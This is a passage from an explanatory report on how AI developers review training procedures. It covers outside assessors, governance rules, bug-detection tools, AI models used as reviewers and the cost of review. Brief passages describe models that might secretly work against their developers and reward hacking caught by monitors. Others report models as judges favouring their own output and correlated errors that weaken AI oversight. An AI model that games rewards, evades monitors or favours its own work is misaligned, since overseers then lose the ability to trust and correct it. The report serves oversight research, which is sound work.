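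David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and blamed the company's culture. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), Robinson argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". 24 часа's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ* (2026), a Bulgarian report, adds that Robinson thought OpenAI's employees were capable and tried to make good decisions, but that constant product launches left too little room for caution. Robinson wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

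### Assessors from outside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic later agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Its employees are to share information with them, except in categories that Anthropic said have a high risk of leaking, such as the design of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports these terms, along with an OpenAI pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed the company's safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

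In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes what each will examine:

- *Apollo Research* will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- *METR* will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run and is expected to assess its monitoring afterwards.
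- *Transluce* will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- *Goodfire* will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can see material that outsiders rarely get, such as unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused.

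Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

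The restriction on conversations matters because much of what a reviewer needs to know is in the planner's head, as Raff found when writing to researchers whose papers were hard to reproduce. An employee who knows that a setting was a last-minute compromise might mention it over lunch, but would probably not ask the company for permission to tell an assessor. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn may make staff even more cautious. The company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they had been pushing for more cooperation with outsiders.

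The scope is also limited. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce comes closest, because it will see documents from the safety cases and may learn in early 2027 how test results affect releases. For now, most of this work is closer to an audit than to a review of a procedure. It could improve the next training run, but it might find an error in the current one only after the error has caused damage.

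### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind has named the bodies that approve its response to a dangerous capability, including its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). The policy doesn't specify which of them must act in a given case. The review begins only when a model reaches an alert threshold in testing. If an engineer sets up the test incorrectly and the model scores too low, the councils may never review the model. Someone would have to review the test procedure separately to catch that mistake.

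In the same comparison, Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. These bodies decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they probably do not read the settings for a run.

There seems to be no comparably detailed public account of who reviews training procedures at Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. xAI requires code review for changes to Grok's instructions, but that is a check on a live service and gives little evidence of how xAI reviews training runs. These companies may have careful reviewers whom they have never mentioned, but customers and regulators cannot tell a developer with a good private process from one with none.

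Published frameworks tend to be vague about authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Independent oversight was largely missing. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Several developers also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry if one company took more risks.

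The study scored written frameworks, and a company might have a risk officer whom its framework doesn't mention. OpenAI's vetoes are also newer than the study. But vague wording is still a problem, because an engineer who finds a serious error the night before a run needs to know whom to call and whether that person can stop the run.

### How independent the reviews are

The table compares the main arrangements on the four aspects of independence.

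| Review | Separate from the author? | What the reviewer knows beforehand | Whom the reviewer answers to | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's certification of environments | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | A repaired environment cannot return without it |
| Isolation checks by Anthropic's outside testers | Not required | How the sandbox should work, often from having built it | The testing company | Testers can delay or end a test |
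| OpenAI's dissent | Yes, but perhaps on the same team | The team's finished safety case | OpenAI | None, but the team must answer |
| OpenAI's senior approval | Partly; research managers answer for the run | The safety case | OpenAI's top management | Each leader has a veto |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Yes | Material that OpenAI has agreed to share | Their own organisations, on terms agreed with OpenAI | None announced |

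At OpenAI, the people who can veto a run are under the most pressure to finish it, while the outside assessors are the most independent but have no announced power to delay anything. The dissenter could link these two groups, but only if leaders read the dissent as well as the run team's answer to it. OpenAI could also let a dissenter delay a run for a day or two while someone outside the team checks a specific fault. Some of those delays would be unwarranted, but the two employees who wrote to executives before the July break-in had no such option.

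### Internal audit and the law

Some researchers want AI developers to have internal audit departments, as banks do. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2023 that internal auditors should report directly to the board and judge whether the company's risk management works. They could also receive complaints from employees who didn't trust their managers. These auditors would check a sample of past runs to find out whether a second person had really reviewed each procedure, what that person found and whether anyone acted on it. They would not normally look for technical errors such as a wrong learning rate. Their audits would reveal the sort of gap between policy and practice that observers found at the Sydney hospital, where nurses rarely did the independent checks that policy required.

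OpenAI's September guidelines already call for auditors with enough access to test a safety case. Those auditors could fill much of this role if they reported to the board committee rather than to the managers responsible for the run.

The law requires developers to manage severe risks but leaves most details of review to them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, how they use outside assessors, and how they make sure staff follow the framework. A company could satisfy these duties without having a second engineer read the instructions for a training run.

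The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It asks companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk processes work, which is close to what Schuett proposed. It also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. But neither the Act nor the code appears to require an independent check of each training procedure.

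OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the European code, according to its May 2026 announcement. The framework applies the risk assessments it describes to released models, and to some models in internal use when the danger is that they might evade oversight. It may not cover a model that is still in training, even though the September incident happened during training. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so it may still review such runs voluntarily.

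American developers also face pressure from voluntary agreements and lawsuits. In late September, technology companies agreed with the White House on a nonbinding code of conduct that calls for stronger internal controls. OpenAI has separately cited its commitments under a White House accord as one reason for admitting outside assessors. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control and that the company put growth ahead of safety. A court may eventually decide whether OpenAI was careful enough, but a lawsuit over past incidents provides no way to find a faulty instruction before the next run starts.

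## How much of the review can automated tests and AI models do?

Automated tests can do most of the checks that compare one known value with another, and can repeat them before every run. They are much less useful when nobody has written down the right value. Even then, AI models can read a procedure and point out likely faults, but they raise false alarms and often make the same mistakes as one another.

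### Checks on settings, machines and short runs

A schema is a file that lists every setting a program accepts, with its type and permitted range. Before a run starts, a script can reject any setting that breaks the schema. An upper limit would have caught a mistake in Colossal-AI, a framework for training models on many processors. The default size for the blocks of data its machines exchange was once 12 terabytes, and its developers later reduced it to 12 megabytes.

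*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 resolved bugs from three frameworks. Configuration errors were one of the four most common causes. Many were in the frameworks' own files and scripts, so a developer can inherit a bad setting without typing it. Although 48% of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, engineers often had trouble tracing a symptom back to the fault, because nearly every cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms.

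A schema accepts any value in the permitted range. If the planner meant 0.0002 and typed 0.002, both learning rates would probably pass.

A second kind of check compares the live system with the procedure. In one bug that Yu and colleagues describe, the software ran two steps in the wrong order and kept using a default learning rate. The settings file could have been correct, so only reading the value from the running program would have revealed the problem. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check its training software, including a test that each job runs the exact software versions its framework declares. If a check cannot complete its comparison, the system reports an inconclusive result and never a pass, a rule that other developers should copy. This kind of check still misses a bad instruction in the procedure if the system carries it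 out correctly.

Short trial runs can find some faults that don't show up in the settings or the procedure. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) offers 18 checks that need only one small batch of data. One replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the model's outputs for the other examples change. If they do, the model is mixing data that it should process separately. This check found such a bug in a published image model.

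Gwardys also planted bugs in 191 models of types the tool had never been tried on, and it detected 78% of them, compared with 40% for an older set of checks. The planted bugs were of kinds that a one-batch test can reveal, so the 78% doesn't measure the share of all errors that such a test would catch. Among real bugs, checks that run before training could catch only 3 of 28 PyTorch bugs that programmers had reported on Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 silent errors from another collection.

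Finally, a staged release limits the damage from errors that get through. The developer gives a new version to a small share of users, compares the results with those of the old version, and restores the old one if something looks wrong, though this does not recover leaked data. The trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it does appear, which Anthropic failed to do in 2025 when it first released the faulty server changes for Claude to a small group.

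| Check | Fault it could catch | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation against a schema | Block size of 12 terabytes | Wrong learning rate within the permitted range |
| Comparing the live system with the procedure | Open internet connection | Procedure that asks for the wrong thing |
| Short trial run | Part of the model that never learns | Fault that needs rare data or thousands of steps |
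| Comparison with a trusted reference | Model split wrongly across processors | Error that both versions share |
| Staged release with rollback | Common drop in quality | Rare fault; harm that nobody can undo |

### Comparing a run with a trusted reference

Engineers usually monitor a training run through its loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors that should fall as it learns, but the loss often falls even when something is wrong. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced a bug that made a model look up the wrong internal values for some words when its parameters were split across processors. The faulty run's loss took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run's by 3%. Their tool, TTrace, found the bug in 54 seconds.

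TTrace compares the split version with a simpler version that runs on one processor, which programmers are less likely to get wrong. It works as follows:

1. *Measure the normal rounding error.* Computers round numbers, and splitting a calculation changes the order of the additions and so the rounding. TTrace runs the simple version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The difference between the two runs at each point in the model sets the threshold for that point.
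2. *Describe the split.* The engineer writes short notes on how the framework divides each tensor, or array of numbers, between processors.
3. *Run both versions for one training step.* They start with the same parameters and data. Each tensor gets an identifier based on its place in the model and the calculation, so that TTrace can match it with its counterpart.
4. *Reassemble and compare.* TTrace joins the pieces of each tensor, checks for gaps and overlaps, and computes the relative difference ‖*A* − *B*‖ / ‖*A*‖. Here *A* is the tensor from the simple version, *B* is the reassembled one, and ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of *A*'s squared entries. If *A* is (3, 4) and *B* is (3, 4.5), the relative difference is 0.5/5, or 10%. A difference well above the threshold suggests a bug.
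5. *Find the source.* One early error can spoil every later result. TTrace therefore repeats the step and overwrites the inputs to each part of the model with identical values in both versions, so that only the faulty part still gives a wrong output.

This works only if ordinary rounding errors stay small as they pass through the model. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected error in a new model's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than exponentially. The two bugs they plotted produced errors about 100 times the machine's basic rounding error, far above the normal level.

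TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the team reproduced from public reports, plus 3 new ones that NVIDIA, the framework's developer, confirmed. The team gives no overall false-alarm rate. The largest models don't fit on a single processor, so engineers may have to test a smaller version, which might not have the same bugs.

Choosing a threshold can be difficult. In Amazon's tests, correct runs differed from the reference by up to 3.44 times the normal noise and faulty runs by at least 4.35 times, so the limit of 4 separated them only narrowly. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids thresholds by requiring two runs to match bit for bit. Engineers first have to remove harmless sources of variation, such as different random seeds, and they need another run that performs the same calculation.

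ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has used OpGuard to diagnose 20 bugs in its own training. One was in a run on a thousand processors, and experts had already spent five days experimenting without finding its cause. The faulty run first differed from a correct one at step 3,081, by only 0.00001 in the loss. A short trial run would not have caught the bug, because it appeared only with a rare pattern of data.

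The best indication of how much these comparisons add comes from Amazon, where Wen and colleagues tested five new models on up to three frameworks each and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared one part of the training with a trusted reference found 29 of the silent problems first. Trial runs of the full recipe found only one of them first, although they also caught 20 problems that were not silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed their trial.

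In one case, the software loaded part of a model's parameters with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, so the run passed. An AI agent found the mistake by reading the code. If the procedure had stated the expected starting loss, anyone comparing the two numbers could have found it too.

Only 4 of the 61 problems were first found by reading code. This is weak evidence against reading, since the agent read the code while preparing the tests and not as a separate review, but it suggests that a developer who relies on reading alone will miss many problems. The tests, however, need a reference implementation to compare with. One of the five models had no suitable one, so Amazon's system returned no verdict on its layers.

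### Rules learned from healthy runs

Developers without a reference can instead check a run against rules that should hold in any correct run. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of 88 silent training errors. Users' code caused 32% of them, frameworks caused another 32%, and most of the rest came from mathematical software, hardware and compilers.

The most damaging example came from BLOOM, an open language model that Hugging Face helped train on 384 processors for three and a half months. A bug made copies of the same parameters diverge on different processors. The loss looked normal, and engineers took 10 days to notice the problem and another 9 to repair the model.

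The tool TrainCheck learns its rules from programs that work properly. From a small example run, it can learn that certain parameters must stay identical on every processor. In tests it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while methods that monitored the loss and similar signals detected 2. One of the two it missed was a run that stopped too early because the software had miscalculated the number of steps, an error that a person with the procedure could have caught by comparing two numbers.

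TrainCheck's false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs. On a real problem, using rules learned from a single, quite different program, 48 of its 100 warnings were irrelevant, though engineers could dismiss most of these quickly because they followed obvious patterns. TrainCheck could also learn a mistake as a rule if all the example programs shared it.

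No tool of this kind can cover everything. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that there is no universal standard of correctness for detecting silent bugs, because the right result depends on the function, data and context. Someone therefore has to decide what result counts as correct for each test.

### Errors in serving a model

Silent errors also occur after training, in the software that runs a model for its users. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved cases from two popular serving frameworks. The most common symptom (43.8%) was a lower score on standard tests, with answers that still looked reasonable. In one case, a model's score on a reasoning test fell by nearly 30% without warning, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations.

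The team's tool, Ekka, divides the work between an AI model and ordinary arithmetic. The AI model reads the code of the faulty framework and of a trusted one, works out which parts correspond, and writes a program to line up their outputs. Ekka then calculates, for each part:

error ratio = (faulty framework's difference from a high-precision result) / (trusted framework's difference from the same result)

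If both frameworks have only normal rounding errors, the ratio is close to 1. Ekka looks for the first part where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays there. Nearly all correct parts had ratios below 1.41, and the faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to over 1,000.

Ekka included the faulty part among its top three candidates in 80% of first attempts on 17 real bugs. Two general coding agents that used the same AI model did 28 and 34 percentage points worse. The model was therefore much more useful when it had reliable measurements than when it had to investigate by itself. A diagnosis cost about $30. However, Ekka starts from a known problem, so somebody first has to notice that the answers have got worse.

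### Faults in the hardware

A processor can calculate a wrong result even if the procedure, settings and code are all correct. No review of a document can reveal such a fault. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that Google's Gemini training had disruptions of this kind every one to two weeks, and that Meta had six in a 54-day run. Error-correcting memory helps only partly, because it cannot detect a mistake made during a calculation.

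The researchers deliberately corrupted calculations while training small models. Many of the faults had little effect, but some made training fail completely. Repeating the most recent step after a suspicious change largely repaired the damage. A reviewer can't find a faulty processor by reading the procedure, but can ask whether the procedure includes a test for one and a way to repeat a step.

### AI models as reviewers

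An AI model can review a procedure that nobody has written a test for. For example, it could notice the bad stopping rule in the invented RL run. It can also read far more than a person can. When Anthropic searched its records after the July incidents, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at one a minute.

OpenAI tested this approach on code in a 2024 paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al.). People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI used these examples to train a model to write critiques. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. The models are now old, but having people work with a model still makes sense.

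More recent tests have measured different parts of the problem:

- *Security faults in code.* In September 2025, the security company Semgrep had two coding agents search 11 open-source web applications. Anthropic's Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, but only 14% of its warnings were correct. OpenAI's Codex found 21, with 18% correct. Repeating a search on the same code could also produce different findings. Semgrep sells its own code scanner, so it had an interest in the result.
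- *Reward hacking during training.* Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitoring model caught 95% of certain hacks when it could read the other model's chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only its actions.
- *Reward hacking in finished attempts.* In early 2026, researchers at Patronus AI, a company that tests AI models, had models look for cheating in 517 coding attempts. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 45% of the hacks when it judged attempts separately and 63% when it could compare them with others.

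Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better on all three tests. The finding that context helps will probably hold for longer than the exact percentages. The same model found far more problems when it had the chain of thought or other attempts for comparison, just as radiotherapy physicists found far more errors when they had a written standard. An AI reviewer should therefore receive the actual settings, the code and the records of earlier runs along with the procedure.

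Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose a run has 400 settings, 4 of them wrong, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the wrong settings and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer would raise about 3 useful warnings and 20 false ones. An engineer who has dismissed ten false warnings in a row may well dismiss the next one too, and Anthropic's reviewers did wrongly dismiss some correct warnings. A developer could reduce this work by having the AI reviewer propose a test with each warning, which a script could run.

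AI reviewers also have trouble with intentions that nobody wrote down, such as a rule that the chain of thought must stay out of the reward. A human newcomer would have the same difficulty, but an experienced colleague might remember the rule or ask the planner. Developers can give an AI reviewer a list of such rules, but this helps only with the rules they remember to include.

### When models make the same mistakes

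Using several AI models as reviewers adds less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

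Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much two models' mistakes overlapped beyond the level expected from their accuracy. The overlap tended to increase as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

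Both studies relied heavily on exam-style questions, so their findings on shared mistakes may not carry over exactly to reviews of training procedures. Still, the finding about judges is worrying for any developer that uses one model to check another. A November 2026 test by Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, suggests that the problem remains in current models. On tasks from Epoch's own research, the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

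This matters more as AI models begin to write the procedures. If a model planning an evaluation misreads "offline" as "on stored data", another copy of the model may well make the same mistake and approve the plan. The table shows how much each possible reviewer would have in common with the planner.

| Reviewer of an AI-written procedure | What it shares with the planner | What it is most useful for |
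|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Training and everything already discussed | Slips and contradictions |
| Same model, new conversation | Training | Missing steps; working out a value again |
| Another company's model | Probably much of the training data, and many of the same hard cases | Some of the planner's blind spots |
| Human specialist | The same documents, unless they consult other sources | What the researchers intended; which risks are acceptable |
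| Test written from the original requirement | The requirement itself | Facts about the machines |

The second row shows an advantage of AI reviewers. A human colleague can't easily forget what the planner has already told them, but a developer can start a new conversation that contains only the goal and ask the model to work out the important settings. This makes an independent double check easy to do. It does not remove errors that come from the model's training, so the developer needs a different kind of reviewer to catch those.

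An automated test is the most independent check on anything it can measure. For example, a test to check that a run is offline can try to reach an outside address, and the attempt succeeds or fails regardless of how anyone interprets "offline". The test is no longer independent if the planning model also writes it, because the model may build the same misunderstanding into both the plan and the test. A second model or an engineer should write the test from the researcher's original request, without seeing the planning model's version.

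The human reviewer can then concentrate on what tests can't check, such as whether the reward represents the intended task and whether the run needs internet access. As with any second check, they should write down their concerns before seeing the AI reviewer's. For an important run, the most independent practical combination is probably a set of tests, a model from another company and a human specialist who knows what the run is for. For a routine run with an approved configuration, the tests alone may be enough.

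Amazon's system already separates these jobs to some extent. An AI agent chooses which checks to run, but fixed rules that it can't change determine whether they pass. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records. A human reviewer approves the plan and confirms each problem before it reaches the team that will use the model. Wen and colleagues say that Amazon is moving towards full automation and intends its agent to propose new checks. If the same agent also wrote the training procedure, it could leave the same thing out of the procedure and the checks.

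## How could a developer measure whether its review is worth the delay?

A developer could test its review process by planting known faults in copies of old procedures and counting how many the reviewers find. Counting the comments and approvals already in its records would be easy but less useful. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of 330,343 proposed code changes in 182 open-source projects, found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on code that was risky to begin with, so the comments could still have been useful. But a developer can't assume that a review with more comments is more effective.

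### Planting known errors

Researchers in several fields have tested reviewers by planting faults, called seeded errors, in the work under review. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on scientific publishing, describes a trial in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers. On average, the reviewers found three or fewer of the nine. The journal could not have measured this with ordinary papers, because nobody knows how many errors those contain.

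An AI developer could run a similar test as follows:

1. *Prepare the copies.* Take several dozen past procedures and remove the access keys, so that nobody can start a run from a copy by mistake.
2. *Plant the errors.* Someone who won't take part adds about five faults to most of the copies and none to the rest.
3. *Assign the checks at random.* Each copy goes to its planner for a self-check, to a colleague for a primed check, or to a colleague for an independent review. The primed checker sees the planner's reasons and approval, while the independent reviewer knows only the goal until they have written down the settings and stopping rules they expect.
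4. *Give everyone the same time,* say two hours. Otherwise the test would measure the effect of extra hours as well as the effect of a second person.
5. *Score the results.* Judges who don't know which check a copy received count the seeded errors found, the false alarms and the hours spent.

False alarms matter because a reviewer could find every seeded error by objecting to everything. In the radiotherapy study by Court and colleagues, three physicists flagged every wrong margin and would have looked perfect if the researchers had counted only detections. Judges also need to examine each apparent false alarm, because an old procedure may contain real faults that nobody planted.

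As in the earlier experiments, planted errors probably make the planner's self-check look better than it is, so independent review may have a larger advantage over it than the test shows.

### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the self-check finds 60% of the seeded errors and the independent review finds 80%. With only ten errors in each group, chance could easily produce that gap or hide it. Researchers commonly choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. The number of errors needed in each group is approximately:

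*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 0.6 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 78.4, or about 80 errors per group. Smaller differences need far more errors, such as about 290 per group to tell 70% from 80%.

The checklist experiment by Nealon and colleagues was too small by this standard. It would have needed about 120 errors per group to detect the difference between the trainees' 53% and 70%, but its groups had only 40 and 30.

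The formula also assumes that each error is a separate piece of evidence, but one tired reviewer may miss all five errors in a document. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of errors in each review and *ρ* measures how similar the results within one review are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all found or all missed). With five errors per review and *ρ* = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so each group needs about 110 errors, or 22 reviews. If *ρ* is 0.3, each group needs 35 reviews. Results also cluster when one engineer does many of the reviews, and the test then measures that engineer's skill more than the value of reviewing. A small pilot would help the developer estimate *ρ* before committing to the full test.

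Three groups of 22 two-hour reviews would take 132 hours. Preparing the documents, reviewing the copies without errors, and scoring the results would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company that spends millions of dollars on a run.

### Measuring delay on real runs

Seeded copies can't show how long a review delays a run, because nobody is waiting to start a run from them. A developer has to measure delay on real work, and the randomised experiment on code inspections described earlier is a good precedent. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. Varying the number of reviewers had no significant effect on detection overall, but in direct comparisons single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, and teams of four did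 no better than pairs.

Most of the delay came from waiting. An average piece of code took roughly 7 person-hours to inspect, but the median time from the request to the meeting was about 10 working days. One arrangement, in which two pairs inspected the code in turn and the programmer fixed the defects in between, took 20 days. Only four inspections used this arrangement, so the figure is rough. The researchers dropped the arrangement early because it took so much longer than the others.

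They had agreed with the engineers to drop any method that proved too slow or ineffective, and had used simulations to work out how many inspections they would need before deciding whether to drop one. An AI developer could make the same agreement. It could randomly choose between a primed check and an independent one, or between one reviewer and two, but it should not leave a hazardous run unreviewed for the sake of an experiment.

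In the Lucent experiment, only 13% of the problems that individual reviewers noted before the meetings turned out to be true defects. Many of the others concerned style. A developer should therefore record how many warnings led to a change that affected the run, and how long engineers spent on the rest.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

On a real run, nobody knows how many errors the procedure contained, so the developer can't calculate a detection rate directly. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals, so they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the marked animals turn up in a later catch. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to faults found by different reviewers.

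Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in a procedure, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The other reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 faults. If they also found half of all the faults in the procedure, their list of 10 implies a total of 20:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. With numbers this small, one shared fault more or less changes the estimate considerably. If the lists had shared five faults, the estimate would have been 24 in total, with 7 remaining. If they had shared seven, it would have been about 17 in total, with about 2 remaining. For this reason, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number.

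Dependence between reviewers usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a procedure has 40 faults, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 22 faults, 17 of which the other also finds, so together they find 27. The formula then gives a total of about 28, which suggests that only 1 or 2 remain, but 13 do. The overlap is large because both reviewers find most of the easy faults, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate even when many hard faults remain.

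The estimate can also be too high, because a security engineer and a machine-learning engineer may find different faults and so have few in common. At Lucent, reviewers often found no faults in common, so the formula would have divided by zero, and Porter and colleagues decided not to use the method. False alarms also raise the estimate, since two reviewers rarely report the same one, so the judges should remove them first.

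*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method by comparing their estimates with the known number of defects in eight documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%.

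Correcting the estimates has proved difficult. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* reported better results from sorting the faults into groups and adjusting for past experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found that adjusting an estimate by the size of earlier errors had limits both in theory and in its data. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* still reported a need for experience of using the method in practice.

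Few AI developers will want four people to review every procedure. With two reviewers, the estimate is most useful as a warning. A high estimate of remaining faults gives the developer a good reason to ask for another review, but an estimate of zero may only mean that both reviewers missed the same faults.

Seeded errors can give a second estimate of how many errors remain after review. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 seeded errors and 9 real ones. If the reviewer finds real errors at the same 75% rate, there were 12 real errors, and 3 remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this approach for software testing in 1972. Briand and colleagues cite the software engineer John Musa and his co-authors, who objected that seeded errors were much easier to find than real ones. If so, this estimate would also be too low.

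### When a review pays for itself

Once a developer has a detection rate and a measure of delay, it can compare the two in money. An independent review is worth having when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

- *p* is the chance that the procedure contains a serious error.
- *d* is the extra chance that the review catches the error in time, compared with the planner's own second look.
- *L* is the loss the developer avoids by correcting the error.
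- *C* is the cost of the extra labour and delay, including time spent on false alarms.

If a test found detection rates of 60% for self-checks and 80% for independent reviews, *d* would be 0.2. The table uses that value for two runs, with labour at $150 an hour. All the numbers are invented.

| | Small, reversible experiment | Large RL run | Large RL run with ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious error, *p* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
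| Extra chance of catching it, *d* | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss avoided, *L* | $2,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected saving, *p* × *d* × *L* | $40 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra labour | $300 | $6,000 | $10,500 |
| Delay | $200 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Net result | Loses $460 | Gains $94,000 | Loses $10,500 |

For the small experiment, the planner should start the run and repeat it if something goes wrong. The large run justifies a review that delays it by a day. However, if the reviewer raises ten false alarms that each take three hours to check and together hold up the run for another day, the review is no longer worth the delay.

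Nearly all of that cost comes from delay, so the delay is worth reducing. A review done while the previous run is still using the machines may cost only the $6,000 of labour. At Lucent, people spent far longer waiting for a meeting than inspecting the code, so reserving a reviewer's time in advance might remove most of the delay without shortening the review.

The developer should calculate the break-even point before designing its test. In the middle column, the review is worth its cost if *d* is above 10.6 percentage points. If a test with 80 errors per group gave rates of 60% and 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 6 to 34 points. That result would be statistically significant, but it would not settle whether the review was worth its cost, because the interval includes values below 10.6. The developer would need a larger test or a cheaper review.

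The other two quantities are harder to measure. A developer can estimate *p* from how often past procedures needed a serious correction. The April freeze at Anthropic gives a figure of over 10% for its RL environments, but many of those faults would probably have caused little loss. Records of abandoned training, such as the three days' worth that Anthropic discarded in February, give some idea of *L*.

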